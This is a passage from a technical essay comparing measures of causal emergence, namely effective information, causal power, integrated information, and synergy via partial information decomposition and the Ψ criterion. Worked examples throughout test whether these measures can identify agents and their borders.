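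Read this way, CP measures how efficiently a description uses its states. Suppose a switch stays wherever someone puts it. A description with two states, "up" and "down", has a CP of 1. If the description also includes ten coins that someone tosses at every step, it has 2,048 states, but the present still carries only one bit about the future, so CP falls to 1/11. Leaving out the coins brings CP back to 1, which is a good reason to leave them out, but it doesn't give the switch any more influence over anything.

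A description can even gain CP while losing information. Hoel uses a system of eight states in two blocks of four, in which each state initially leads at random to any member of its own block. He then gradually raises the probability that each state leads to itself, until it leads only to itself. Halfway through, the eight states carry about 1.45 bits about what comes next and the two blocks carry 1 bit, so EI favours the micro level. Grouping the states into blocks raises CP from 0.48 to 1, and Hoel presents this as macro causation that EI fails to detect. It is at least as natural to say that the blocks leave out nearly a third of the information the present state carries about the next.

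The sufficiency and necessity form has no such divisor, and it still rises under matching weights, from 1/7 to 1 in the eight-state chain. The claim of independence is better supported here, because A and B are each sufficient and necessary for themselves under any weights that give both some chance of occurring. The size of the gain still depends on the weights, because the micro score does. If the experimenter sets state 8 half the time, the micro score is 7/13, and the gain falls from 6/7 to 6/13. If we use only the states that occur after the chain starts in state 3, state 8 never occurs, so we have no alternative to A with which to test its necessity, and the entropy form is zero at both levels.

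Comolatti and Hoel provide wider evidence by comparing a dozen measures of causation under three sets of weights: equal weights, states' long-run frequencies, and weights limited to states similar to the current one. They favour the third, because equal weights can bring in absurd alternatives. For example, if a friend forgets to water your plant and it dies, equal weights would count the Queen of England's failure to water it as much as your friend's. Nearly all the measures showed some emergence under each set of weights.

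This is weaker support than a dozen independent results would be, because most of the measures are different combinations of sufficiency and necessity, or of determinism and degeneracy, and several are identical. The main test system also alternates between two groups of states, so its macro description is perfectly deterministic and specific however noisy the micro level is. Any measure that is highest for perfect causes will show a gain there. However, most of the measures also showed emergence in a second system, made of noisy logic gates, whose macro level was not guaranteed to be deterministic and specific.

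### Causes that fit their effects

The rise from 1/7 to 1 comes from changing the grain of both the cause and the effect. We can also change them separately, because their grains don't have to match. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* makes this point for EI, by noting that one can group the causes and leave the effects at the micro level. The next table shows these separate changes for CP, with matching weights throughout.

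| Cause | Effect | Sufficiency | Necessity | Average CP for descriptions of this kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State 3 | State 5 | 1/7 | 43/49 | 1/7 |
| State 3 | A | 1 | 1/7 | 1/4 |
| A | State 5 | 1/7 | 1 | 1/4 |
| A | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Coarsening the effect increases sufficiency, because state 3 can't guarantee state 5 but does guarantee that the chain will be in A. Necessity increases when the cause is coarsened too. Six other states would also have led to A, so state 3 was hardly necessary for that effect, whereas being in A was.

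Hoel gives a realistic example of each. Because of molecular noise, a signal arriving at a neuron can't determine the exact exchange of ions that follows, but it may well be enough to make the neuron fire. If a thermostat reads 20°, the room's temperature was necessary for that reading, but the exact arrangement of the particles in the room was not, since countless other arrangements would have produced the same reading.

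These examples support the principle philosophers call *proportionality*, that a good cause is about as specific as the effect it explains. If someone asks why the thermostat reads 20°, the temperature is a much better answer than a list of particle positions. Proportionality is a better argument for macro explanations than the increase in EI, because it still holds when the weights are matched and doesn't depend on a divisor.

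A's higher score doesn't show that A has a power its members lack. State 3 was enough to bring about A with certainty. Its necessity is low only because other states can substitute for it, and a lit match is no less able to start a fire because there are six more in the box. As with EI, the micro score also depends on how finely we list the states. If A had 1,023 interchangeable states, the micro CP would be only 1/1,023.

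Hoel now says that macro scales add causal power to the micro level without overriding it, and that this handles the problem of causal exclusion better than his first theory did. But the scores in the table are for different pairs of causes and effects, so the difference between them is not an extra amount of causation.

### A shortcut through singular values

Calculating CP for every grouping is possible only in tiny systems. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2024) offer a way to estimate the gain from coarse-graining using only the micro transition matrix, in *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD*. *Singular value decomposition* (SVD) splits a matrix into independent patterns, each with a singular value that gives its strength. If many rows are identical, a few patterns account for the whole matrix and the remaining singular values are zero.

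Zhang and colleagues add up the singular values to measure how nearly one could recover the system's earlier states by running it backwards. The sum reaches its maximum, n, only if every state leads to a different successor. They find that this measure correlates strongly with EI, and treat emergence as the gain in average strength from dropping the weak patterns.

*Causal Emergence 2.0* adapts the idea to CP. It discards the largest singular value, which is at least 1 for any Markov chain, and subtracts the average of the remaining values from the largest of them. The eight-state chain has singular values of 1, 1 and six zeros, so the estimate is 1 − 1/7, or 6/7. This equals the gain in the sufficiency and necessity form and can be calculated without trying any groupings. For ten on–off switches, the matrix has 1,024 rows, and an ordinary computer can decompose it in moments.

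The estimates are not always so close. For Hoel's top-heavy system, the method correctly finds one dominant scale but gives it a value of 0.61, whereas the gain along the path, in the entropy form, is 0.27. For the system with intermediate structure, it finds three contributions of 0.489, 0.06 and 0.06, but the total gain is 0.13. The shortcut seems more useful for detecting that a system has structure at several scales than for measuring how much each scale contributes. Singular values also don't identify which states to group, so finding the macro description takes further work. The method still needs the complete transition matrix, which no one has for a brain or a large neural network.

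### Several levels, or none

Jansma and Hoel connect the theory to agency by proposing that human freedom requires the psychological scale to contribute significantly to the workings of the brain and body. In *Now published*, his announcement of the revised theory in The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel goes further and says that free will requires a top-heavy distribution of causal contributions, in which psychological states dominate. They have not tested these claims on a brain, and the largest systems they analysed had 40 states.

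Even as a necessary condition, it would exclude little, since the eight-state chain is top-heavy too. It may also exclude systems that plausibly contain agents. One such system might be a chess program on a reversible computer, a machine designed so that every step can be undone. Each state leads to exactly one successor, which no other state shares, so CP is already 1 at the micro level and no grouping can raise it. Hoel accepts that causal emergence vanishes in such systems and replies that few scientific models resemble them. That is a fair defence of the theory's usefulness in science. But the program would still compare possible moves and choose among them, and a search by CP would not identify it as an agent.

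More often the search will return several scales. A computer's machine code and its operating system might both contribute, and CP would give no basis for calling one of them the agent. Picking the scale with the largest contribution wouldn't identify the agent either, because the ranking reflects only the property we chose to measure. In *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, a coarser description counts as emergent only relative to a chosen attribute, and more than one description may be best on that attribute.

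All of these scales also describe the same whole. Jansma and Hoel group the states of an entire system, and they note that a transition matrix doesn't determine what parts the system has. If the matrix covers a person and the room they are in, every scale in the hierarchy covers both.

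## Integrated information: choosing grain and border together

Two clocks in different cities have a combined effective information (EI) of 4 bits, although neither affects the other. *Integrated information* (Φ) measures how much of a system's causal constraint on itself disappears when we cut the system into parts. The clocks have a Φ of zero because separating them removes none of this constraint. Φ depends on which parts we include and how coarsely we describe them, so searching for the maximum Φ selects a border and a grain together.

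Tononi's theory of consciousness, integrated information theory (IIT), holds that a conscious system is a maximum of integrated information (Φ). In *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), he expected Φ in the brain to be higher for small columns of neurons than for single neurons or whole brain areas, and to peak at timescales of tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

We can use the calculation without accepting the theory. In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) distinguish "strong" IIT, which identifies conscious experience with the theory's quantities in any physical system, from "weak" IIT, which seeks only measures that help explain consciousness in particular experiments. The best-known evidence for IIT comes from sending a magnetic pulse into the brain. The electrical response is more varied and spreads further in conscious people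 than in people under anaesthesia or in deep sleep. Barrett and colleagues say that weak IIT explains this as well as strong IIT does, and rival theories arguably do too. The evidence doesn't bear on whether Φ identifies an agent's border correctly, which we can ask about systems that nobody thinks are conscious.

### Perturb, cut, compare, search

Suppose two switches each copy the other at every step. We set the pair to each of its four states equally often, hold everything outside it fixed, and record what follows. We then cut a link by replacing its signal with a coin toss. In the 2022 version of the theory, the loss is

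loss = p log₂(p / p′)

where p is the probability of the next state that the system most strongly specifies, and p′ is the probability of that state after the cut. With both links intact, p is 1. Cutting one link makes one switch random, so p′ is 1/2 and the loss is 1 bit. A similar calculation works backwards, from the present state to the one before it, and the smaller result counts.

The score comes from the cut that does the least damage, after an adjustment for the number of links it severs. If the first switch copies the second, but the second copies only itself, then nothing runs from the first to the second. A cut in that direction does no damage, so the pair scores zero. A system can score above zero only if every part both affects the rest and depends on it.

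Finally, we repeat the calculation for every set of parts. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) gives an example with three units, in which one unit scores 0.06 alone, 0.17 with one neighbour and 0.13 with both. The border therefore goes around the pair. Coarser descriptions of the same units enter the same competition. (This version calls the score φₛ and uses Φ for another quantity. Earlier versions use Φ for the score itself and calculate it differently, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable.)

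### When a coarser grain scores higher

Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues (2016), in *Can the macro beat the micro?*, searched small neuron-like networks in this way and found that Φ could peak at a macro grain. As with EI, this happened when there was noise or convergence. Grouping gates makes each remaining part constrain its causes and effects more sharply, which can outweigh the loss of detail.

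| Network | Φ of the micro description | Φ of the best macro description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four noisy AND gates, grouped in pairs | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Six noiseless AND gates in a ring, grouped in pairs | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Two gates, with two time steps grouped into one | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| The four noisy gates plus two more | 0.17 (all six gates) | 0.60 (only the original four) |

In the last network, the border depends on the grain, so fixing the grain first also determines where the border falls. When each gate is treated as a separate unit, the highest-scoring system includes all six gates. When the gates are grouped in pairs, it includes only the original four.

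Averaging similar gates describes a neuron poorly because its parts do very different jobs. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2018) therefore groups parts into *black boxes*. The state of a box is the state of its output part at the end of a longer time step, and everything else inside is hidden. The paper's simplest example has three XOR gates (each turns on if exactly one of its two inputs is on), with a delay gate on each of the six links between them. Φ is 0.25 when the nine gates are treated separately and 1.875 when they are grouped into three boxes, each containing an XOR gate and its two delay gates.

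This network has no noise, so the gain comes from how far each constraint reaches. At the micro level, each XOR gate constrains only the delay gates next to it, and a cut can damage one constraint while leaving the other two intact. Between the boxes, each constraint involves two boxes acting jointly and reaches all three, so any cut damages every constraint.

### An agent that catches falling blocks

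Albantakis and colleagues used black boxes in the most direct attempt so far to locate an agent with a measure of causal emergence. Their simulated creature lives in a world 16 units wide and 36 high, where blocks fall diagonally, one at a time. It must catch blocks of size 3 and 6 and avoid those of size 4 and 5. It is three units wide, with a sensor at each end that detects a block directly above, and two motors that move it left or right. Because of the gap between its sensors, it must combine readings over time to judge a block's size. It gets 97.7% of trials right.

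A genetic algorithm had evolved the network for this task in an earlier experiment. Two sensors feed three internal nodes, A, B and C, which all connect to one another and drive the motors. For the new study, Albantakis and colleagues replaced each internal node and each motor with one of the five boxes in the 72-gate brain. The creature behaves exactly as before, but the new brain takes four ticks to complete each step of the original network.

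They then compared the two descriptions in one state, with A and C on and B off.

| | Gates inside A, B and C | A, B and C as three boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of parts | 43 | 3 |
| Irreducible constraints from single parts | 43 | 3 |
| Irreducible constraints from parts acting jointly | 12 | 2 |
| Average strength of a constraint | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Φ | 0.032 | 0.213 |

In both descriptions, the least damaging cut is to a single link between two gates inside box B. At the micro level the cut affects only those two gates, but at the macro level it also weakens the constraints that A and C place on B. Using the same cut for both makes the comparison fairer, because a macro description can't score higher by leaving out a weak link inside a box.

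The border runs around A, B and C. The sensors only send signals to these nodes and the motors only receive them, so any larger set has zero integrated information. Albantakis and colleagues accept that the sensors and motors are then technically part of the environment. This is an odd result for a theory of agents, since an agent is supposed to act on its surroundings. The result also depends on leaving the world out of the model. The motors move the creature, which changes what its sensors detect, so a transition matrix that included the falling block would contain a loop through the motors and sensors.

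Next, they traced one move to the left back to its causes. In a noiseless network, their method usually finds the smallest part of the previous state that was enough to produce an event, and measures the strength of the link in bits. One motor's output gate was on because both of its inputs had been on (2.0 bits), and the other's was off because one of its inputs had been off (0.415 bits). The two gates share no inputs, so the combination of their states had no cause of its own at the previous tick. At the macro level, a sensor together with A and C caused the first motor's state (1.30 bits), A alone caused the second's (0.25 bits), and the combination of the two states had a joint cause of its own (0.35 bits).

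Albantakis and colleagues conclude that only the macro level explains the move as a single action. But they compared a macro step, which covers four ticks, with a single micro tick. When they followed the micro causes further back, causal strength peaked every four ticks at the output gates of A, B and C, which they call bottlenecks. Node A influences both motors, so the micro histories of the two motors also meet at A. The bottlenecks seem to me the better result, because they appear at the micro level without anyone assuming the boxes. *Integrated Information is not Causation* (2023) objects more generally that IIT's argument against reductionism conflates information with causation.

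The experiment shows that Φ can be higher for a coarse description of a working agent than for a finer one. However, the researchers built the boxes themselves instead of searching for them, and they compared only two grains. They acknowledge that some smaller set of gates, or an intermediate grain, might have a still higher Φ.

### Which groups count as units

The rule for choosing the grain has since changed. In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier versions of the theory were inconsistent, because they treated a system as made of macro units and then cut through the insides of those units. The new rule keeps units whole but restricts which groups of parts can be units. A group qualifies only if its own φₛ is above zero and higher than that of any system built from its parts at the same or a finer time grain. Each unit has exactly two states, and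 no two units share parts. The right grain is the qualifying set of units that gives the whole system the highest φₛ.

Their smallest example has two units, A and B, both currently off. In this state, each has a 5% chance of being on at the next step. The chance would be 6% if only its neighbour were on, and 95% if both were on. Cutting a link replaces the neighbour with a coin toss, which raises the chance only from 5% to 5.5%, so the pair's φₛ is just 0.005. But each unit alone has a φₛ of zero, so the pair qualifies as a macro unit. If we count the macro unit as on only when both parts are on, it has a 99.7% chance of staying off and a 90% chance of staying on, and its φₛ is 0.788.

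Much of this increase comes from grouping, but some occurs because a single unit has no parts to cut apart, so all its information about itself counts. Without a cut, the original pair would already score 0.14. The entry test can also be very weak, since the original pair passes with a φₛ of only 0.005. In another of Marshall and colleagues' examples, a pair with the same φₛ fails because each of its members scores 0.024 alone.

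The block-catching agent fails the new test. Signals run in only one direction inside boxes A, B and C, so each box scores zero by itself and can't be a unit. In a second revision, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) argue in *Intrinsic cause-effect power* that a system must have more than one possible next state before it can make a difference to itself. They therefore cap the score so that a fully deterministic system gets zero. Both descriptions of the agent are deterministic, as are the two switches that copy each other, so they all score zero.

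A macro grain can still have the highest φₛ under the 2026 rule. Marshall and colleagues describe a noisy network of eight units with weak feedback inside each black box, where φₛ is at most 0.135 at the micro level and at least 1.118 for two boxes. But the network has no task or surroundings, so the theory currently lacks a worked example of an agent that satisfies its rules.

### One winner or several

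Under IIT's *exclusion* rule, only the highest-scoring of a set of overlapping systems exists as an entity in its own right, whether the systems differ in border or in grain. This gives a single answer where the CP score can return several scales, but only because the rule stipulates one.

Marshall and colleagues had earlier found three peaks in Φ in a network of 55 NOR gates (each turns on only if all its inputs are off). Φ was 0.453 for the gates themselves, 0.080 for boxes that act as AND and OR gates, and 2.333 for five larger boxes that each take a majority vote. Each value was higher than that of any neighbouring description, and an engineer would recognise all three as levels of the design. Under the exclusion rule, only the level with five boxes exists from the system's own perspective.

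Marshall and colleagues defend the rule in *Intrinsic units* by arguing that it would explain why people are conscious but nations are not, and why we see motion in a film but don't experience individual neurons firing. They accept that other peaks are useful to scientists studying how a system works. Because this defence is about consciousness, it gives us little reason to exclude overlapping agents. A firm can pursue a goal while its employees pursue theirs, and a method that identifies both as agents is better than one that has to exclude either.

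Exclusion also makes a system's status depend on its neighbours. In the three-unit example, the pair scores 0.17 and all three units together score 0.13. If stronger links to the third unit raised the trio's score above the pair's, the pair would lose its status even if nothing inside it had changed. Because Φ depends on the current state, borders can also move from moment to moment, and Barrett and colleagues expect this to be typical. But in a model of cell division in yeast, the same eight proteins remain a peak at the micro grain in all eight states of the cycle for which researchers can calculate Φ.

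### Equal weights and enormous searches

Aaronson's objection to equal weights applies here too, since φₛ gives a macro unit's two states equal weight however many micro states each contains. In the example with units A and B, "off" covers three micro states and "on" covers one. If we weight them 3/4 and 1/4, the macro score falls from 0.788 to 0.36. The macro unit still scores far above 0.005, but more than half of its original score came from the equal weighting.

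IIT's defenders have a reason for equal weights that isn't in Hoel's light switch example. Albantakis and colleagues argue that a system is only ever in one state, so the frequencies of its states are available to an outside observer but not to the system itself. This may be a good reason if the aim is to describe what exists for the system. But someone trying to find an agent in the world is an outside observer, and has no obvious reason to ignore those frequencies.

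The size of the search is a more immediate obstacle. Black-boxing adds about ten choices of output for each of the 4,140 ways to group eight parts, at every time grain. The 2026 rule allows far more choices. With two parts and one time step, there are 14 ways to decide which micro states count as "on". With four parts over two steps, as in each box of the eight-unit network, there are 2²⁵⁶ − 2, or about 10⁷⁷. Marshall and colleagues tried one promising choice, so 1.118 is only a minimum. Even for the 43 gates of the block-catching agent, the standard software couldn't calculate Φ exhaustively, and Albantakis and colleagues had to exploit the network's modular layout.

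Marshall and colleagues say their principles can offer at most heuristic guidance in practice, because no one has a brain's full transition matrix. Barrett and colleagues go further, arguing that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems and that researchers have so far computed only proxies for it. *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings* (Leung and Tsuchiya, 2022) applies one such proxy to activity recorded from fly brains. The normalised scores peaked at a timescale of about 5 milliseconds. This suggests a useful timescale for studying the fly's brain, but it doesn't establish which system is the agent.

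### The same behaviour without a loop

A network whose signals run only forwards has a Φ of zero, whatever it does. Yet we can turn any looped network into a forward-only one if it runs for a limited time. For the block-catching agent, we would build a separate copy of A, B and C for each step of a trial. Each copy would read the sensors and the previous copy's state, then move the motors at its own step. The new network would make exactly the same moves. But no signal in it would return to where it started, so every set of parts would have a Φ of zero and the search would find no agent.

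Critics of IIT call this the unfolding argument. IIT's defenders accept the result, because the theory concerns how a system's parts constrain one another, not which function they compute. That position is coherent for consciousness, since two systems that behave alike might still differ in what they experience. It is much harder to defend for agency, which we normally attribute to a system by what it does. It would also rule out an agent within any single pass through a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

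Loops do have a practical advantage, because three nodes in a loop can carry information forward indefinitely, whereas the unfolded creature needs new hardware for every step and stops working when it runs out. Most long-lived agents built from a limited number of parts therefore probably contain loops. A search by Φ may often find something near the centre of these agents, but a score of zero is not evidence that no agent is present.

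## Synergy: information held by the whole and not by its parts

EI, the CP score and Φ all require a complete transition matrix, but researchers can calculate a newer group of measures from recordings alone. These measures compare how well a whole system predicts its own future with how well each part does so separately. They are meant to detect *synergy*, information available only from the parts together.

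### Three equations and four unknowns

In 2010, Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed *partial information decomposition*, which divides up the information that two sources provide about a target. *Redundant* information is available from either source alone, *unique* information from only one of them, and *synergistic* information only from both together. *Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) uses a person's eyes as an example. Either eye can see an object's colour, so that information is redundant, while information about stereoscopic depth is synergistic because it requires both eyes.

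The purest case of synergy is the exclusive-or (XOR) gate, which turns on if exactly one of its two inputs is on. Suppose we set each input by tossing a fair coin. Someone who sees only one input still has even odds of guessing the output, so each input alone provides 0 bits of information about it. Together the inputs determine the output, so they provide 1 bit, all of it synergistic.

Most gates are harder to analyse, because ordinary mutual information gives only three equations:

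I(first input; output) = redundant + unique to first

I(second input; output) = redundant + unique to second

I(both inputs; output) = redundant + unique to first + unique to second + synergistic

The right side has four unknowns, so we can't find any of them without a further rule, usually a formula for redundancy. In an AND gate with the same coin tosses as inputs, each input alone provides 0.311 bits about the output, and the two together provide 0.811 bits. Both rows below fit those figures.

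| Redundant | Unique to each input | Synergistic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |

*Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) defends the first row, arguing that two independent inputs have no information in common. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that the gate itself can create redundancy. If either input is off, the output must be off, so independent inputs can still provide the same information about it. According to *Partial Information Decomposition as a Unified Approach* (2015), three proposed measures give the second row. Choosing the second row's rule over the first's more than doubles the gate's synergy.

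Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. Williams and Beer's own formula can count information as redundant when two sources provide equal amounts of it, even if they provide different information. Suppose the target records two independent coin tosses and each source is the result of one toss. Each source provides 1 bit about a different toss, but the formula counts 1 bit as redundant, and the equations then require 1 bit of synergy too.

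Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that no formula for dividing information into parts can meet three reasonable requirements at once, each a familiar property of information itself. The first is that no part is negative. The second is that relabelling the outcomes doesn't change the parts. The third is the chain rule, by which redundancy about two things equals redundancy about the first plus redundancy about the second once we know the first.

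The XOR gate shows the conflict. The sources are its two inputs, and the target is both inputs and the output. If we start with the first input, redundancy is zero, because the second input provides no information about it. Once we know the first input, it can provide nothing new about the rest of the target, so the total is zero. If we start with the output instead, redundancy is again zero at first, because neither input alone provides any information about the output. But once we know the output, each input reveals the other, so both sources provide the same bit about the first input, and the total is 1 bit. The two totals should be equal, because the target is the same.

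### Emergence as an advantage over single parts

In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) use this decomposition to define causal emergence. V is a macro variable computed from the system's present state, possibly with some noise. It is causally emergent if it provides information about the system's future that no single part provides. A stricter version requires that no group of k or fewer parts provides that information.

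Hoel compares a macro description with the complete micro description, while Rosas and colleagues compare V with the parts taken one at a time. The complete micro state always predicts the future at least as well as V does, so their definition is consistent with the data-processing inequality and doesn't need different weights at each level. Rosas and colleagues suggest that it also removes the apparent paradox of a macro variable that depends entirely on its parts but has causal power they lack. It does so only in the sense that the parts lack this power individually, since together they still predict everything V predicts. Causal exclusion therefore remains a problem.

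Emergence can take two forms. In *downward causation*, V helps to predict what an individual part will do. Suppose that at every step, two of three bits take new random values, while the first turns on if an even number of the three were on before, and off otherwise. No single bit predicts the first bit's next value, but the *parity* of all three (whether the number of bits on is even or odd) predicts it perfectly. This is less strange than the name suggests, since an ordinary XOR gate does much the same thing.

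In *causal decoupling*, a macro variable predicts its own future or another macro variable's through information found in no single part. Rosas and colleagues call the extreme case a "statistical ghost", because it persists without influencing any individual part or being influenced by one. A system can show both forms at once.

They also prove that a system has an emergent macro variable if and only if its parts have synergy about its future, so in principle we could test for emergence without choosing V. But the number of terms in the decomposition grows so quickly that a full calculation is intractable for six or more sources (Riedl and Rosas, 2026, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*).

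### The Ψ criterion

Rosas and colleagues therefore offer a simpler test for a chosen V:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σⱼ I(part j now; V later)

The researcher has to supply a division of the system into parts, a recording of each part over time, and a candidate macro variable V. If the result, measured in bits, is above zero, V is emergent by the 2020 definition under any compatible redundancy formula. The calculation involves only two variables at a time, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of parts.

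Suppose three bits take new random values at each step, but their parity stays the same with probability 0.9. Let V be the parity. Its present value provides 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about its next value, where 0.47 bits is the entropy of a two-way outcome with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. No single bit provides any information about the next parity, because the other two are random. Ψ is therefore 0.53 bits. Even someone who knew all three bits couldn't predict any one of them at the next step.

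EI, by contrast, shows no causal emergence in this system, because it is 0.53 bits for both the eight micro states and the two parity states.

Rosas and colleagues tried Ψ on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Some patterns of cells, called particles, hold together and travel across the grid. The researchers set two particles on a collision course on a grid of 225 cells and used V to record which types of particle were present. The value of V before the collision provided 0.99 bits of information about its value a thousand steps later, and Ψ was 0.58. It provided at most 0.009 bits about any individual cell, which suggests that the particles are close to causally decoupled.

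Rosas and colleagues also used recordings from 64 electrodes on a macaque's brain as it reached for objects. V was the position of its wrist, which a trained decoder estimated from the electrodes. Ψ was 1.28 bits over intervals of 8 milliseconds, and stayed positive for intervals of up to about a fifth of a second. This is evidence that the electrodes jointly held information about the movement. But the division into electrodes depends on the choice of measuring equipment, and they note that in recordings of this general kind, each electrode detects a mixture of sources.

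### Ten copies of one bit

Suppose a system consists of ten identical copies of one bit that never changes, and let V be the value of that bit. V provides 1 bit about its own future, but each copy also provides 1 bit about V's future, so Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9. It is negative because the formula subtracts the same bit ten times.

In this case V really isn't emergent, since any one copy reveals it. But we can add the three parity bits to the system, making 13 parts, and let V consist of both the copied bit and the parity. V now provides 1.53 bits about its future, including 0.53 that no single part provides, so it meets the definition of emergence. Yet Ψ is 1.53 − 10 = −8.47. So although a positive Ψ is evidence of emergence, a negative Ψ is not evidence against it.

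In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (January 2026), Sas, Rosas and colleagues correct for this by adding back what Ψ subtracts too many times. If all n parts share some information about V's future, Ψ subtracts it n times, so the first correction adds it back n − 1 times. For the ten copies alone, the score becomes −9 + 9 = 0. Further corrections deal with information shared by successively smaller groups. In the 13-part system, the corrections for groups of 13, 12 and 11 have no effect, because every such group includes a parity bit that shares nothing with the copies. The fourth correction, for groups of ten, raises the score to 0.53.

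They tested the method on ten simulated birds and on schools of ten Japanese sweetfish in a tank. V was the centre of mass of the flock or school.

| System | Ψ | After the first correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated birds that don't avoid one another | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Simulated birds with moderate avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Simulated birds with strong avoidance | 0.34 | almost unchanged |
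| Fish, average of six recordings | −0.01 | 0.98 |

Birds that don't avoid one another circle in a rigid formation, so their paths reveal much of the same information. The fish also provide a lot of redundant information. The correction makes both scores positive, as anyone watching the animals might expect. Birds with moderate avoidance score highest at first, but the rigid flock scores highest after all the further corrections. Ten animals is also a small number for a method intended for large systems.

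Unlike Ψ itself, the corrections require a formula for redundancy. Sas and colleagues use the smallest amount of information that any single part provides. Liardi and colleagues point out that this has the same weakness as Williams and Beer's formula. Suppose ten unconnected switches start in random positions and stay there, and V is the list of their positions. Ψ is 10 − 10 = 0. Each switch provides 1 bit about V, so the formula counts 1 bit as redundant, and the first correction raises the score to 9 bits. Sas and colleagues defend their choice by noting that it behaves much like other redundancy measures when the variables follow bell curves. With other data, the correction may replace false negatives with false positives.

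### Prediction and intervention

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel objects to any theory of causal emergence based on mutual information, on the grounds that mutual information depends on which data we collect, while causation by definition does not. If each gate in a ring copies the one before it, every gate's state is necessary and sufficient for the next gate's state. But the mutual information between the ring's successive states depends entirely on how varied the starting states are, and is zero if the ring always starts in the same state. Ψ has the same problem in the parity example. If the three bits have even parity in 99% of the starting states we record, Ψ falls from 0.53 to about 0.025 bits, although the rule governing the bits is unchanged.

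Rosas and colleagues reply that, for observational data, they claim causation only in the economist Clive Granger's sense, in which a cause is something that helps predict what happens later. They also criticise EI for counting transitions that a system may never make. Mediano and colleagues add that the same formulas can support an interventionist reading if the data come from suitable interventions. They attribute the gap between prediction and causation to unmeasured variables, such as an unrecorded brain region that drives both the recorded activity and the arm.

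This is a good defence of Ψ as a measure of prediction. But we may not be able to tell from recordings alone whether a person's intention moves their arm.

A May 2026 proposal, *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, decomposes effective information (EI). The EI of each part counts as its unique contribution, and synergy is the EI of the whole minus the sum of these contributions. This gives 1 bit of synergy for an XOR gate and 0.189 bits for an AND gate.

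Because the experimenter sets every combination of the parts' states equally often, their starting states are independent, and the paper proves that synergy is never negative in a discrete system. If ten identical bits each preserve their own value, synergy is 10 − 10 = 0. If nine of them instead copy the first, the whole has an EI of 1 bit, all from the first, and synergy is again zero. The experimenter can distinguish these two mechanisms by intervening, but not from recordings in which all ten bits are identical.

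The paper argues that redundancy disappears under these interventions, leaving only synergy. Its proof assumes five properties of redundancy, including the chain rule, but Liardi and colleagues show that four of the five are incompatible. It is safer to read the result for two sources as synergy minus redundancy. For the AND gate, subtracting 0.311 from 0.5 in the second row of the earlier table also gives 0.189.

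Coarse-graining can remove this synergy. One of the paper's examples has six gates, each of which combines signals from several others. Grouping them into the right three pairs produces a macro description with an EI of 3 bits and no synergy, because each pair copies another. A poor grouping has an EI of 1.66 bits but a synergy of 0.39. Choosing the grain with the most synergy would therefore favor the poor grouping over the one that makes the system easiest to understand.

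To apply the method to real data, the researchers trained a neural network to forecast ozone in Hangzhou, China, and intervened on its inputs. They caution that their results describe the trained network and aren't direct evidence about the atmosphere, partly because they left out emissions data.

### Wholes without goals

Ψ can be positive even when a system's parts don't affect one another. Suppose two light switches in different cities start in random positions and stay there, and let V be whether their positions match. V provides 1 bit of information about its own future value, while neither switch alone provides any, so Ψ is 1 bit and V is causally emergent by the 2020 definition. Decomposing EI gives a more sensible answer for the pair, 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

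The result also depends on how we divide the system into parts. If we describe the same two switches by the position of the first and whether the two match, one part reveals V completely and Ψ falls to zero. Mediano and colleagues consider this dependence appropriate, since their theory is about how wholes relate to parts. But someone trying to locate an agent then needs another basis for choosing the parts.

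Even when the parts do interact, synergy shows only that the whole holds information that its parts don't hold separately, which is true of many things that aren't agents. Neither the three parity bits nor the particles in the Game of Life have a goal. Researchers have also measured synergy between the attention heads of a language model and in groups of language-model agents. In both cases it is evidence of joint processing but not, by itself, of a shared goal.

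An agent's goal can also fail the test. Suppose an aircraft has three guidance computers that each store the same destination in case the others fail. The destination may be the most useful thing to know for predicting the flight, but any one computer reveals it, so it can't be emergent by the 2020 definition. Riedl and Rosas observe that redundancy makes a system robust, while the failure of a single part can destroy synergy. An agent that pursues its goal reliably may therefore have good reason to store that goal redundantly.

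## Levels that can be described on their own: closure and renormalisation

A macro level has *closure* when we can predict its future from that level alone as accurately as from the micro level. For example, if three guidance computers each store an aircraft's destination, the destination is not synergistic, but anyone forecasting the aircraft's route needs only the destination and gains nothing from knowing which transistors hold it. Unlike the CP score or the Ψ criterion, closure doesn't require the macro level to outperform anything.

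### Software and hardware

In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had worked on the Ψ criterion, develop this idea into a theory of emergence. They use software as their model of a closed level. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the new value of c depends on the values of a and b, and not on the spins of the electrons in the computer's transistors. Rosas and colleagues ask when a gas or a brain has such a level.

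Their main tool is the *causal state*. Two histories of a process belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next. A fair coin has one causal state, because every history of tosses gives the same forecast. A clock hand that steps around four positions has four. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them form the process's *ε-machine* (epsilon-machine), the simplest machine that predicts as well as the full history does.

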